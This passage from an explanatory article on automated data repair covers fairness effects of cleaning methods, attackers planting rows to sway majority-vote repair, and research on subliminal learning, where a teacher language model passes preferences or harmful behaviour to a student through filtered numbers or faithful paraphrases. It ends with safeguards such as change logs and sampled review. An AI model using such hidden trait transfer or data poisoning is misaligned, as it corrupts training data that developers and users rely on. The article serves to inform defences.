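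The table shows how often repair significantly changed a gap when the groups differed in one characteristic, such as sex, race or age:

| Repair | Gap | Narrower (fairer) | Wider (less fair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Precision | 30.6% | 22.2% |
| Missing values | Recall | 14.8% | 37.0% |
| Missing values | Approval | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| Outliers | Recall | 3.7% | 48.7% |
| Labels | Precision | 33.3% | 47.6% |

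Flipping labels narrowed the gap in recall between groups in 81% of cases but widened the gap in approval rates in more than 75%. It also raised overall accuracy in over 60% of cases, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have accepted many repairs that made approval rates less equal. Across all the repairs, 25% to 32% made the model less fair, depending on the type of classifier, while 14% to 16% made it fairer.

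The result also depends on the groups compared. When Guha and colleagues compared groups defined by two characteristics, such as white men and Black women, filling in missing values narrowed the precision gap in 51.9% of cases and widened it in 5.6%.

Entering a constant such as "missing" when a category was missing was one of the simplest repairs and one of the better ones. It improved fairness in 35 cases, compared with 18 for other ways of filling in categories. A constant can work better because it lets the model learn that the field was empty. In one census dataset, for example, the occupation field is empty for people under 18 because the question doesn't apply to them, and entering the most common occupation records a job for every child.

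The researchers grouped their results into 60 combinations of dataset, group, error type and fairness measure. In 53 of them, at least one repair method did not make the model less fair. In 30, at least one made it fairer, and in 17, at least one improved both fairness and accuracy. These counts reflect the best result from several methods, so they don't support choosing a method without testing it.

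The datasets have no verified correct versions, so many of the "repaired" values may have been right to begin with. Guha and colleagues suspect this is why replacing outliers reduced accuracy in nearly half of cases. They also found that the *CleanML* software, which they had extended for the study, had a bug that sometimes attached results to the wrong cleaning technique. They fixed the bug for their own tests, but *CleanML*'s earlier comparisons of individual techniques may contain such errors.

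### Votes that spread a planted value

Many repair programs replace a value that differs from the majority. In the Chicago restaurant example, two identical wrong ZIP codes outnumbered the correct one by accident. An attacker can create such a majority deliberately.

Suppose three rows give a company's correct address, and an attacker adds four rows with the same false one. Majority repair overwrites the three correct addresses, so the table now has seven false addresses instead of four. The repair also removes the disagreement that could have alerted a detector, so if the program keeps no record of its changes, the table looks clean.

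Giving more weight to reliable sources can help. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes methods that jointly estimate how reliable each source is and which claims are true. In one example, such a method correctly identifies Hawaii as a person's birthplace, although only one of three sources lists it.

But these methods usually have no verified answers to learn from. *New Bounds on the Accuracy of Majority Voting for Multi-Class Classification* (2023) explains that they often start by giving all sources equal weight and then treat the first result as the truth. If the majority was wrong, the sources that agreed with it get more weight in the next round. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) found that malicious contributors could substantially increase the errors of such methods.

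Another defence is to look for copying. *Data Fusion* (2015) notes that independent sources often share true values but rarely share false ones, so many shared false values suggest that one source copied another. A program can then give each copy less than a full vote. But it still has to estimate which values are false, and a few planted rows may not provide enough evidence of copying.

### Traits that pass through a faithful rewrite

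Developers increasingly use language models to rewrite training text. Research on subliminal learning suggests that a rewrite may be unsafe even if it preserves the meaning of the original.

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that one language model can pass a trait to another through training data that doesn't refer to it. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out any output that referred to owls, then trained a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. In other tests, harmful behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way.

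Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested paraphrases, which are closer to what a repair program would produce. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed traces of the animal. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 examples and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases from a model that hadn't been given the instruction.

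The student's preference rose by 19.1 percentage points for dolphins and 11.1 for eagles. The effects for elephants and wolves were below 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant. The content of the sentences hardly mattered, since the preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points when the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults about them.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. An instruction to love cats shifts these activations h in roughly the same direction for every input x, and the average shift is a vector:

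$$v = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \bigl[\,h(\text{cat instruction} + x) - h(\text{neutral instruction} + x)\,\bigr]$$

This shift makes the model talk about cats and slightly changes which numbers it picks in an unrelated task. A student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires a similar shift, and with it the preference for cats. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it generated data, the student acquired almost no preference for cats. They found the same mechanism in paraphrased text.

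It also explains why the effect usually requires the teacher and student to share a base model, since a different model represents cats in a different direction. Some related methods work across different models, apparently because faint clues about the trait remain in the text.

How the student is trained matters a great deal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

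$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Here r is the rank, which limits how many directions the change can have, and α sets the change's size. A matrix with 4,000 rows and columns has 16 million weights, but a rank-1 change has only 8,000 trainable numbers. Nief and colleagues found the effect only at certain ranks and not at all when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt from its training, but in 12.9% without it.

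Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tuned the learning rate separately for each LoRA rank and found that lower ranks transferred the trait more strongly. With 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time. The same data can therefore be almost harmless in one training run and have a large effect in another. With 500,000 different examples, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly, so the effect isn't limited to LoRA.

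*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports the effect in models that process images. But most of this research concerns simple preferences that researchers deliberately gave the teacher, and it doesn't show that an ordinary rewriting model passes on anything harmful. In the paraphrase experiment, when the teacher had no animal instruction, its text had no significant effect on how often students chose dolphins or eagles.

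### Matching safeguards to harms

Each kind of harm has a safeguard that addresses it fairly directly, though researchers have tested some of these much more than others:

| Harm | Safeguard | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered meaning | Declare each column's type before importing data | Formatting cells as text stopped the gene-name conversions | Setting up every column |
| Lost groups | Compare group shares, and require the repair to preserve them | Liu and colleagues preserved the shares they chose | From almost no extra deletions to about twice as many |
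| Unequal outcomes | Test several repairs and measure results for each group | A method that did no harm existed in 53 of 60 cases | Training more models and knowing people's groups |
| Spread of planted values | Keep conflicting values until independent evidence settles them | Weighted voting alone is open to attack | Conflicts stay in the data for longer |
| Traits passed on by rewriting | Test the rewriting model and record which text it wrote | Gisler and colleagues suggest this but did not test it | Tests for traits that nobody may have thought of |

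Comparing group shares can take little computation. *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans* (2024) describes mlinspect, a library that tracks group shares through each step of a data pipeline and adds a constant amount of computation per row. It can catch indirect effects, such as a filter on county that changes the age distribution. It wouldn't necessarily catch Nadeef's change to one person's race and birthplace status, because a single edit barely affects the shares.

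Catching such edits requires the original data and a log. A useful log entry gives the old value, the new value, the program that made the change and the reason for the change. For the restaurant, the entry might include "row 1, ZIP code, 60608 to 60609, two matching rows against one". A reviewer could then see how weak the evidence was and restore the old value.

*Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-grained Provenance* (2023) presents a system that creates such records automatically. It compares the table before and after each step and stores every changed value in a database, along with the values it may have come from. These records can become unwieldy, so a developer can have the system record several steps as one. The system can detect that a step filled in a missing value, but not how. By default, it lists every value in the column as a possible source, so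 a repair program still has to record the reason for each change.

Keeping the original data and a log of every change isn't always acceptable. A public record of the links deleted from LAION-5B, for example, would have guided people to illegal images. In such cases the developer has to either restrict access to the original and the log or delete them, and if they are deleted, nobody can check the repair later.

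Developers can also limit what a program may change. Locally reversible errors, such as a state attached to a city's name, are good candidates for automatic repair because the correct value is still in the row. For other errors, the program can flag the cell without changing it. Ni and colleagues tested the veto, which allowed changes only to cells that Raha had flagged. It usually did more good than harm, but it could not protect correct cells that Raha flagged by mistake.

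A person can check a random sample of the remaining edits. If all n edits in the sample are right, the highest error rate p that is still plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so } p \approx \frac{3}{n} \text{ for large } n$$

If all 300 edits in a sample are correct, the overall error rate is probably below 1%. But if a small group accounts for 2% of the edits, the sample contains only about six from that group, and even if all six are correct, the group's error rate could be as high as 39%. A reviewer who cares about small groups should sample each one separately. Reviewing samples would not have caught the dolphin preference, because the paraphrases were faithful.

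Finally, developers can test the model on data that the repair program has never changed. This shows whether the repair helps with real inputs, whereas a test set repaired by the same program may share its mistakes. Guha and colleagues left the test labels unchanged for a similar reason, although they did repair the test features. For rewritten text, Feng and colleagues recommend checking for a suspected trait both by asking about it directly and by looking for it in answers to everyday requests. When asked for a favourite animal, many of their student models answered "Qwen", the model's own name, but still mentioned the teacher's favourite animal in other answers.
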